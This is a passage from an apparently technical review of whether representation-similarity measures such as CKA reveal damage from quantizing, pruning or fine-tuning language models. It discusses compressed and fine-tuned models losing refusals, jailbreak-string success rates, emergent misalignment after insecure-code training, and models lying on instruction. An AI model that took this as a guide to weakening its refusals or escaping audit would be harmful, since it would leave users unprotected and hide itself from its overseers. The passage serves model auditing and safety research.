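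The paper gives no error bars. If all 480 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard error of a difference between two versions would be about 3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2 for Nemotron. The real sampling error is probably smaller, since a model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never. However, scores might also vary between training runs, and the paper reports no repeat runs. Results were better with the CKA term in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other, so a small benefit is plausible.

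Even a real benefit from the CKA term would not show that the drift had done harm, because the term gives the copy information about every layer of the original, which could help it learn even if the drift were harmless. A better test would be to distil many copies on outputs alone and check whether those with lower CKA did worse on the benchmarks. Tu and colleagues do not claim that higher CKA must mean higher accuracy.

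Some of the drift may not affect the outputs. Before a model scores the vocabulary, it rescales each token's final activations to a standard size, so changes in their length mostly disappear, but these changes still affect CKA at the last layer. Suppose four tokens have activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and distillation triples the length of the first two. CKA falls to 0.78, but after rescaling the activations are unchanged. The paper does not report how much of Nemotron's drop to 0.740 came from such changes. Recalculating CKA after the rescaling step would show how much they contributed.

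### Wrong answers from an intact structure

The rounded Qwen3-4B shows that a model can lose accuracy while its CKA stays near 1. Zhou and colleagues examined this kind of loss question by question. Of 7,777 facts that Llama-3.1-8B recalled correctly, such as people's birthplaces, a 4-bit GPTQ version got 2,116 wrong. They then compared the two versions' activations on the lost facts.

The CKA scores between layers formed nearly the same pattern as in an 8-bit version, but slightly weaker. Zhou and colleagues also compared the 50 directions along which each version's activations varied most, using a score that is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. At 4 bits, the score stayed above 0.8, even though the model now answered all of these questions incorrectly.

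At 2 bits, the CKA pattern disappeared and the overlap between the main directions fell to nearly zero. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models fail in two ways. At 4 bits, errors weaken the signal for the right answer, which usually remains among the model's top few choices. At 2 bits, the layers stop working properly, the right answer drops thousands of places in the model's ranking, and the model produces common words such as "the".

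Ordinary benchmarks already reveal the second kind of failure:

| Bits per weight | MMLU | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.4% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 1.0% |

The 3-bit version lost more than four-fifths of its mathematics score, but the overlap between its main directions and the original's dropped only in the early layers, then recovered and levelled off in the deeper ones. Measures of overall structure can therefore look fairly normal even when a model is useless for some tasks.

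These results don't rule out that CKA can detect milder damage. Zhou and colleagues present CKA as heatmaps, without testing whether the slight weakening at 4 bits exceeds the variation between harmless copies. They also found that the cosine similarity between the two versions' activations varied more on lost facts than on retained ones, so scoring each input separately might reveal more than computing a single score for the whole set.

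Repairs provide further evidence that the 4-bit model still held most of the lost facts. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits restored 67.9 percent of them, and amplifying the prediction from the model's most confident layer raised this to 75.2 percent. The starting score of zero exaggerates the gain, because the researchers tested only questions that the 4-bit model had answered incorrectly. A 4-bit AWQ version answered 28.2 percent of them correctly without repair. This selection also means the test can't show whether the repair made the model fail questions it had answered correctly.

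### Why outputs survive shifted activations

In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) explain how a model can keep working after rounding shifts its activations. They rounded Qwen3-32B to NVFP4 without calibration, and its average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 points.

Part of the explanation is that errors from different layers partly cancel. Each layer adds its result to the activations it receives. If e is the error that a layer inherits and n is the error in what it adds, the squared size of the total is

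‖e + n‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖n‖² + 2 e · n

The last term is negative when the new error partly or fully opposes the inherited one. Suppose the inherited error e is (3, 0). A new error of (−1, 2) gives a total error of (2, 2), with length 2.8. A perpendicular error of the same size would give a total error with length 3.7.

Over the first 48 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, this last term cancelled about half of what the new errors would otherwise have added. In an untrained copy with random weights, the term was close to zero and the final error was 5.5 times as large, even though the weights had lost just as little precision. When Chen and colleagues removed the opposing part of the new errors in layers 17 to 48, the final error relative to the activations nearly tripled. Nearly all the cancellation came from how layers respond to disturbed inputs, so the trained model seems to correct some of its own errors.

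The remaining error has little effect on the outputs because of the geometry of the last step. Rounding rotated the final activations by an average of 12.5 degrees. The model scores each token by comparing these activations with a fixed vector for that token, and the angle between the two changed by only 0.16 degrees on average. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a rotation in a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular token's vector, so it barely changes the angle between them. In d dimensions, the expected change in angle is the rotation multiplied by about √(2 / (π(d − 1))), which is roughly 1/90 in this model.

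High-ranking tokens are also the least affected, because the score depends on the cosine of the angle and these tokens tend to have smaller angles. A change of 0.16 degrees alters the score by 1.6 percent at 80 degrees and by 16 percent at 89 degrees.

Scattered errors like these hardly lower CKA either. Suppose a layer's activations vary equally along 100 directions, and rounding spreads random errors with 4 percent of the total variance over 5,000 directions. Each token's activations then turn by about 11 degrees, but with enough tokens CKA would still be about 0.999. This could explain why the rounded versions of Nemotron and Qwen3-4B had such high CKA.

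The protection is incomplete. In Qwen3-32B, rounding changed the most probable next token at 8.3 to 12.7 percent of positions, depending on the text. At the lower rate, that would be 83 changes in a 1,000-token solution. Most may be harmless, but a harmful one could occur at many points in a long calculation. Consistent with this, Tu and colleagues found that rounding lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 9.5 points on hard programming problems but did not lower it on easy ones. Chen and colleagues studied only single predictions, so the link to long answers is an inference.

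### Pruned models

CKA can also stay high after pruning has badly damaged a model. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) examines pruning that deletes whole layers instead of setting single weights to zero. With half the layers gone, the models answered school science questions no better than chance, but the CKA between their remaining layers and the original models' deep layers was still high. The paper concludes that high similarity "does not necessarily imply effective decision discrimination".

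*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B. Dropping parts of the model one at a time mostly left its activations and next-token scores with high cosine similarity to those of the full model. These similarities could not explain why pruning harms free-form writing more than multiple-choice answers.

The evidence on ordinary weight pruning is more favourable to CKA, although it comes from other kinds of model. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) pruned image-recognition models and found that CKA with the original often stayed above 0.8 with 40 percent of the weights removed, while accuracy fell much more steeply. A score of 0.8 is high for unrelated models, but the rounded language models above scored 0.98 or more, so an auditor who expected such values would treat 0.8 as a clear alarm. *Task complexity shapes internal representations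 and robustness in neural networks* (2025) pruned a transformer one layer at a time and found that neither CKA nor classification performance fell much until about 40 percent of a layer's connections had been removed.

### Using CKA to locate and repair damage

CKA may be more useful for finding the damaged parts of a model than for judging the whole model. In *SPEAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) quantized one weight matrix at a time, left the rest of the model at full precision and measured how far CKA fell at the last layer. They then attached small correction modules to the matrices that caused the largest drops.

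The table gives the perplexity of three Llama models on web text after plain rounding to 4 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-word loss, so lower is better. Random and CKA-guided placement used the same amount of memory.

| Placement of corrections | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.34 | 15.82 | 8.65 |
| Random matrices | 21.42 | 14.71 | 7.95 |
| Matrices chosen mainly by CKA | 18.04 | 13.38 | 7.72 |
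| Every matrix | 17.91 | 13.25 | 7.64 |

The CKA-guided version performed nearly as well as correcting every matrix, while using about a third of the memory. The drop in CKA therefore helps identify which matrices matter, at least for next-word prediction.

Which matrices were damaged most depended on the compression method. In Llama-2-7B at 3 bits, the worst damage was in layer 30 after plain rounding and in layer 1 after GPTQ. At 4 bits, giving each group of 128 weights its own scale moved the damage towards the early layers. In the 1B model under GPTQ, damage was more spread out at 3 bits than at 4, so the selection rule included 38 percent of the matrices instead of 14 percent.

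Different compression methods produced similar rankings of the worst-hit matrices. At 4 bits, rank correlations with AWQ's results ranged from 0.77 to 0.98, but 7 to 32 percent of the matrices in one method's worst-hit group were missing from the other's. An auditor therefore can't rely on checking the same few layers in every compressed model.

Damage also varied between texts. Liu and colleagues compared the activations of the original model and its 4-bit version on nine texts, at each token position. At 25 to 66 percent of positions, the cosine similarity between the two versions' activations was more than 0.2 higher for the best text than for the worst. Averaging over all tokens hides this variation.

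*CKA-Guided Modular Quantization* (Zhang, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) tried GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant on each layer and kept whichever gave the highest CKA with the original. No method was best for every layer. For Llama-3-8B, the mixed model scored 74.3 percent on GSM8K, compared with 72.9 for the best single method and 77.2 for the original. The study does not compare CKA with a simpler rule, such as choosing the method with the smallest squared error, so the gain may come from mixing methods rather than from CKA. The 3-bit results need clarification, because they are labelled "predicted" in the caption, which also gives a different score for the original 3B model.

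Zhang and colleagues measured each layer's result before it was added to the activations the layer had received. An audit that measures after this addition can miss a layer whose own contribution has failed, because the received activations pass through unchanged. Zhou and colleagues saw this at 2 bits, where the combined activations kept some structure even though the contributions from individual components had lost theirs.

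### Refusal and truthfulness

Of the kinds of damage compression can cause, loss of refusals seems the most likely to be missed by a whole-layer score. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared refusal directions in two Llama chat models before and after compression. The cosine similarity between the original and new directions was at least 0.99 in quantized versions and ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 in versions with half their weights removed.

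The researchers conclude that this difference explains why pruning harms safety more than quantization does, but their own results for pruned models fit that explanation poorly. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests succeeded, first as written and then with added text designed to defeat refusals. Wanda uses sample text to choose which weights to remove, and the researchers used either refused harmful requests or ordinary instructions.

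| Version | Cosine with original direction | Plain requests | With added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | 1 | 16% | 9% |
| Magnitude pruning | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Wanda, refused requests | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 3, original | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Wanda, refused requests | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Wanda, ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

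The first two pruned versions of Llama 2 had almost the same cosine, but one complied with 60 percent of plain requests and the other with 17 percent. In both models, the Wanda version whose direction had changed less was easier to attack with the added string.

The cosines may be low partly because the researchers did not always measure the refusal direction at the same place in the model. For each version, they chose the layer and token position whose direction controlled refusal best. That location stayed the same in every quantized version but changed in most pruned ones. The one pruned version where it stayed the same also had the highest cosine, 0.90.

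High cosines don't guarantee safety either. Kadadekar's quantized models lost most of their refusals with cosines above 0.97. One possible reason is that a cosine ignores length. If the average difference between refused and answered requests shrinks from (0, 3) to (0, 1), the cosine between the two vectors is still 1, but the signal for refusal is only a third as strong. It would be easy to measure that length too.

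Chhabra and Khalili did not calculate CKA or any other whole-layer score, so we can only infer what CKA would have shown. Removing half the weights would probably lower CKA in all the pruned versions, including those that still refused most requests, so a drop would not show that refusal was damaged. In quantized versions, CKA would probably stay near 1 whether or not the model still refused.

Knowing the original refusal direction did help repair the pruned models. Chhabra and Khalili slightly strengthened one layer's output along that direction in each model. In the magnitude-pruned Llama 2, the success rate of plain requests fell from 60 to about 48 percent. Scores on five ability benchmarks changed by no more than 2 points.

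Truthfulness raises a different problem, because a model can represent the truth and still give a false answer. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models whether simple statements were true, sometimes after telling them to lie. Linear probes on the upper layers of a 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B separated true from false statements almost perfectly, even when instructions to lie made its answers wrong. The 16-bit original showed the same mismatch between representations and answers. Quantization therefore did not cause the mismatch, and comparing the two versions should not be expected to reveal damage here.

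Fu and colleagues did find a clear loss in another model. Qwen2.5-14B correctly judged 91.8 percent of pairs of statements joined by "and". Its 4-bit GPTQ version scored 93.4 percent, but its 4-bit AWQ version scored only 73.7 percent. These two versions would make a good test for CKA because they compress the same model to the same number of bits, but only the AWQ version got worse at the task.

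## Do direct comparisons reveal what safety tuning changed?

Direct comparisons can show how far tuning moved a model's activations, and sometimes in which layers, but there is little evidence yet that they show what safety tuning changed. Most studies so far compared models tuned for reasoning, ordinary language tasks or general user preferences. Two examined tuning that made models less safe, and in both cases tests of the models' answers had already revealed the problem.

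### Whole-layer scores on general text

A model can become much better at reasoning while its CKA with the earlier version stays close to 1. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) put models through mid-training on about 27 billion tokens of high-quality text, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In models whose mid-training had included science, reinforcement learning raised scores on a set of graduate-level science questions by 17 to 28 points. Yet CKA between the versions before and after reinforcement learning stayed above 0.998 on three kinds of input in all three models the researchers checked.

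A CKA score of 0.998 does not rule out an important change. CKA barely falls when a model loses a direction with little variance, and losing a single direction can be enough to stop a model from refusing.

The size of a change to the weights did not predict behaviour any better. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning altered about 5 percent of the weights whether or not the model had been through mid-training, but it worked well only on the mid-trained models.

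Similarity can fall much further after supervised fine-tuning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, some with reinforcement learning and others with supervised fine-tuning. CKNNA, the score that compares only close neighbours, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

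In this case, lower similarity accompanied a real loss of ability. The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised copies lost more of them as they improved at the new task. However, ordinary benchmarks such as MMLU detected these losses. A measure based on outputs, the KL divergence between the tuned and original models on the new task, also accounted for 71 percent of the variation in how much the language models forgot.

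Neither study involved safety training. If reinforcement learning for safety changes activations as little as reinforcement learning for reasoning does, CKA on general text will stay near 1 whether or not the model has learned to refuse. After supervised safety tuning, CKA might fall mainly because the model has learned a new style of answer. Both points are inferences. They fit Jeong's finding that base and instruction-tuned versions usually represent emotions in nearly the same way, and the very small change in brain similarity between AmberChat and AmberSafe.

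### Drift on harmful and harmless prompts

Comparing drift on two kinds of prompt can help distinguish a change in safety from a general change in style. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for tuning that weakened safety in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which already had safety training, on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems.

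Both models became less safe after tuning, even though the training data contained nothing harmful. The 3B model complied with 10.0 percent of 300 harmful requests before tuning and 20.3 percent after. The 7B model's compliance rate rose from 13.3 to 25.3 percent. Scores on graduate-level science questions changed by less than 3 points, so this benchmark would have missed the decline in safety.

The researchers then ran the original and tuned versions on the harmful requests and on 300 ordinary instructions. For each layer, they calculated

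drift ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio of 2 means CKA fell twice as far on harmful prompts. The table gives results for some of the 3B model's 36 layers, which are numbered from 0.

| Layer | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | Drift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
| 15 | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.920 | 0.957 | 1.88 |
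| 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 26 | 0.775 | 0.844 | 1.45 |
| 30 | 0.593 | 0.668 | 1.22 |
| 35 | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |

An auditor using CKA alone would focus on the last layer, where CKA fell below 0.5. But the drop there was almost equal on both kinds of prompt, which suggests a general adaptation to the new training data. The ratio peaks in layers 20 to 26, at 1.45 to 2.27. In the 7B model, it peaks in layers 15 to 19, at 1.25 to 1.50.

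Layer 6 has nearly the same ratio as layer 23, but Zhu and colleagues dismiss the high ratios in the early layers as noise because the drift there is tiny. If each CKA value could be off by up to 0.005 in either direction, the true ratio would be between about 2.1 and 2.5 at layer 23, but could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.8 at layer 6.

This rule is harder to apply to the 7B model. Layers 9 and 10 have ratios of 1.32 and 1.31, higher than the 1.25 at layer 19, which the researchers count as part of the peak. They exclude the two earlier layers because the drift there is small. But CKA on harmful prompts fell by 0.079 and 0.087 in those layers, about as much as the 0.080 drop at layer 20 of the 3B model, which they include in that model's peak.

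A ratio above 1 also doesn't prove that safety changed. CKA depends on how much the inputs differ from one another, and harmful prompts may be more alike than harmless ones. Suppose tuning adds a variance of 1 along a new direction to both sets. If the harmless prompts originally vary along one direction with a variance of 10, CKA falls to 10/√101, or 0.995. If the harmful prompts have a variance of only 5, it falls to 5/√26, or 0.981. The same change to both sets therefore produces a drift ratio of about 4.

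Measuring models that were tuned without becoming less safe would show how often this happens. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a Gemma model, a Ministral model and Qwen2.5-14B on similar data, and none of these complied with more harmful requests afterwards. But the published layer profiles cover only the two models that did comply with more. Comparing AmberChat with AmberSafe in the same way would test whether the ratio also changes when tuning adds safety.

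The peak may have another explanation. After tuning, the 3B model wrote out its reasoning before 46 percent of its answers to harmful requests, which the original model never did. Of the answers with reasoning, 41.7 percent were harmful, compared with 1.9 percent of the rest. The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model started to write, so some of the extra drift on harmful prompts could reflect a shift toward writing out reasoning first rather than a weaker tendency to refuse.

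Zhu and colleagues also trained linear probes, and interpret the results as showing that the models still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on that knowledge. The claim about recognition is well supported, because a probe could tell harmful from harmless prompts with 98 percent accuracy both before and after tuning. There is weaker evidence that the models stopped acting on what they recognised. It comes from a probe that predicted whether the model would refuse, and the original 3B model refused so often that always guessing "refuse" was right about 92 percent of the time. The probe first beat this baseline at layer 18, by 0.6 percentage points, or about two prompts in 300. If its lead was as small in other layers, it could have disappeared after tuning by chance.

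According to the paper's introduction, the refusal rate fell from over 90 percent to the level of random chance. This contradicts the paper's results, in which the tuned models still declined 75 to 80 percent of the requests.

### Preference tuning and turning between layers

Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026), in *MENTIS*, compared instruction-tuned models with versions further trained on human preferences. This is closer to safety tuning, although preference training also rewards helpful answers. Their measure, torsion, describes how much activations turn between one layer and the next. Its main version takes the activations of all the tokens in a text at two neighbouring layers, with column averages subtracted, as tables C₁ and C₂. With T tokens,

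M = C₁ᵀC₂ / T

torsion = ‖(M − Mᵀ) / 2‖

Each entry of M measures how one activation in the first layer varies with one in the second. Subtracting the transpose, Mᵀ, removes the symmetric part, such as simple stretching, and leaves the part due to rotation. If two unrelated activations each have a variance of 1 and the next layer rotates them by 30 degrees, the torsion is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71.

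The researchers calculated torsion separately for each version of a model and subtracted one value from the other. Like comparing two brain scores, this can miss changes because very different models can have equal values. A layer that rotated the activations by 30 degrees in the opposite direction would also have a torsion of 0.71, so the measured change would be zero.

Saha and colleagues found small changes, between 0.002 and 0.008 on a baseline of 0.97 to 0.99. The changes were larger on safe prompts than on unsafe ones in all four pairs of models, which they take as a sign that preference tuning does more than add refusals. The largest change was around layer 30 in OLMo and layer 14 in Mistral. In Llama it was at layer 20 on average, but the standard deviation was 13 layers in a 32-layer model, so the average is a poor guide to where Llama changed most.

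The paper presents torsion as better than CKA at distinguishing safe from unsafe prompts. Torsion ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other with probability 0.89, compared with 0.61 for CKA. But an auditor already knows which prompts are unsafe and needs to distinguish changed models from unchanged ones, which this test doesn't measure. The paper also treats it as an advantage that torsion's values varied more than CKA's between concepts, such as justice and war, but a noisier measure would also vary more.

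A more serious problem is that the paper lists the same checkpoint as both the instruction-tuned and the preference-tuned version of Mistral, and does the same for Llama. When the researchers deliberately compared a model with itself, torsion changed by less than 0.0001. But they report a change of 0.0078 for Mistral on safe prompts, the largest of the four. Preference tuning can't have caused that change if the list is correct, and if the list is wrong, the paper doesn't establish which models it compared.

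The paper doesn't name the Tülu checkpoints. Only the OLMo pair is clearly documented as one version from before preference training and one from after. The scale of the results is also unclear, because the paper reports average changes of 1.74 for moral concepts and 1.47 for factual concepts, hundreds of times larger than the changes for individual prompts. Until these points are resolved, the results are weak evidence about preference tuning and even weaker evidence about safety.

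### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Finding the layers that changed is useful only if those layers affect the behaviour in question. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), using four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to classify sentiment, answer questions about a passage or translate English into French, then measured how much each layer had changed and how much it contributed to the task.

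To estimate the contributions, they used edge attribution patching, which scores every connection between a model's components:

1. They removed the informative words from an input. In "a sometimes tedious film", for example, they masked "tedious".
2. They recorded how much this changed the signal passing along each connection.
3. They multiplied that change by the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer depends on the signal.

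If masking the word lowers a signal from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the connection's score for that input is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The researchers averaged the scores over many inputs and kept the 400 highest-scoring connections. As a check, they replaced the signals in those connections with signals from the masked inputs. Performance fell by 79 to 86 percent, compared with 44 to 67 percent when they did the same to 400 random connections.

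The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were more evenly spread. CKA showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a layer's change is only weakly related to its importance. The charts broadly support this, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient, so it is unclear how weak the relationship is.

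A further experiment suggests that the effect of fine-tuning depends on which components change. A model often gets worse at an old task when it learns a new one. Li and colleagues identified the components that two tasks shared, froze them and trained the rest of the model on one of the tasks. Performance on the other task was 2 to 84 percent better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

None of these tasks involved safety, but Zhu and colleagues ran a related test when they tried to prevent the damage in their models. During reasoning training, they penalised movement along a safety direction in the layers where the drift ratio peaked. This worked for the 7B model, which fulfilled 11.3 percent of harmful requests instead of 25.3 percent. For the 3B model, the share fell only from 20.3 to 18.7 percent, a difference of five requests out of 300. The 3B model's safety returned to its original level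 only after they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32, several of which had ratios barely above 1.

The layers selected using the drift ratio were sufficient in one model but not in the other. Penalizing more layers did not always help. When the researchers extended the penalty to layer 23 in the 7B model, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled rose to 19.3 percent. Each setting appears to have had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

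### Looking for a particular change

More targeted methods test for a specific kind of change, but they require more preparation. The table shows what an auditor needs in addition to the original and tuned models.

| Method | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Projection onto a refusal or safety direction | Harmful requests, usually with examples of refusing and complying |
| Projection onto an alignment direction | A base model from before instruction tuning |
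| Activation differences | Text for both models to read, and a way to interpret the differences |
| Adapters that describe safety changes in words | Many other tuned models with known changes in safety |

Projection measures how far tuning moved the activations along a chosen direction. Zhu and colleagues built their safety direction by giving the original model 520 harmful requests, each followed once by a refusal and once by the start of a harmful answer. The direction ŝ is the average difference between the two sets of activations, scaled to length one. The shift for each prompt is

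d = (h_tuned − h_original) · ŝ

A negative value means the activations moved away from refusal. In the peak layers of the 7B model, the average shift on harmful prompts was −7.08, as expected for a model that had become less safe. In the 3B model it was only −0.013, because some layers moved towards refusal and others away. The 3B model's harmful answers had doubled, but an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed this.

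The researchers also report that prompts with larger shifts away from safety had larger increases in harmfulness. The rank correlations are 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B model, calculated only on the roughly one-third of prompts whose harmfulness score changed. But a positive shift means movement towards refusal, so if a positive score change means a more harmful answer, these positive correlations show the opposite of what the researchers claim. The correlations would support the claim if the researchers subtracted the tuned model's score from the original model's, but they don't state the order of subtraction.

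The penalty's success is better evidence that this direction matters, but the penalty may have made the 7B model safer mainly by making it reason less often, rather than by restoring refusals. It cut the share of answers that began with written-out reasoning from 60 to 18 percent. About 40 percent of such answers were harmful both with and without the penalty.

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) used a different direction to study a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct that Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned to write insecure code. After this training, the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Giordani subtracted the base model's average activations from the instruction-tuned model's and called the result the alignment direction. In the early layers, the harmful model's position along this direction was close to the instruction-tuned model's,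 but in deeper layers it moved back towards the base model's.

Giordani concludes that the training eroded earlier alignment and did not create new harmful behaviour. The models' outputs offer some support. The base model and the harmful model assigned about the same probability to a harmful example answer, while the instruction-tuned model assigned it a much lower probability.

However, the alignment direction includes everything that instruction tuning changed, including style and format. Suppose a model has two activations, written (style, safety). The base model's average is (0, 0) and the instruction-tuned model's is (4, 3), so the alignment direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the tuned model's position along it is 5. A model that loses all its safety but keeps its style has activations of (4, 0) and a position of 3.2. A model that loses its style but stays safe has activations of (0, 3) and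 a position of 1.8, so it appears to have lost more alignment than the unsafe model.

Betley and colleagues had also fine-tuned models on the same insecure code with prompts that asked for it for educational purposes, and those models did not become harmful. Such a model would have been a good control, because if it also moved back towards the base model, the movement would not be a sign of lost safety. Giordani used the educational prompts to compare training signals but did not project a model trained on them.

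### Describing the changes in words

A projection can only find changes along the direction that the auditor chose. Methods based on activation differences are more open-ended because they compare the two versions of a model on the same text and look for patterns in what changed. A crosscoder, for example, learns a shared dictionary of directions for both models, which can reveal concepts that appeared or shifted during tuning. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, cite 2025 work by Minder and colleagues extending this research to narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are more localised. Yoshida and colleagues note that these methods show where a model changed but do not explain in words what the change means for safety.

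Yoshida and colleagues tried to produce such explanations with introspection adapters, small sets of extra weights that train a tuned model to describe how its behaviour has changed. They collected 213 tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from a public website. They sent 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to each version and to the original model it was tuned from, and a language model rated how far each answer complied. The adapters learned to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

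The researchers also designed an adapter that receives the original model's signals and the changes from tuning as separate inputs. The table shows how often each method was correct on tuned models left out of its training data. The baseline always gives the most common answer in the training data.

| Test | Baseline | Probe | Standard adapter | New adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, familiar categories | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
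| Gemma, familiar categories | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
| Qwen, new categories | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma, new categories | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

The new adapter beat the baseline in every row, by 1 to 8 points, but the gain for Gemma on new categories is too small to be useful. The adapter scored only 26.3 there on a measure that weights all three answers equally, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing. All these results are uncertain because only about a tenth of the 213 models were in the test set. Without an adapter, the tuned models described their own changes worse than random guessing.

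These adapters were the only method here tested on a large collection of models that weren't chosen because they had become less safe. However, training them requires safety measurements from many models, so they depend on the behavioural tests they are meant to replace. They could save time for an auditor screening hundreds of similar models. For a single model, sending the harmful requests directly would be simpler and more accurate.

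Other tools translate activations into text without being trained specifically on safety changes. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations.

An auditor could use such a tool to ask the same question about a model's activations before and after tuning, then compare the answers. The auditor would need to check the tool on both versions, because tuning might change how accurately it interprets the activations. The answers could then differ even if the model handles the request the same way.
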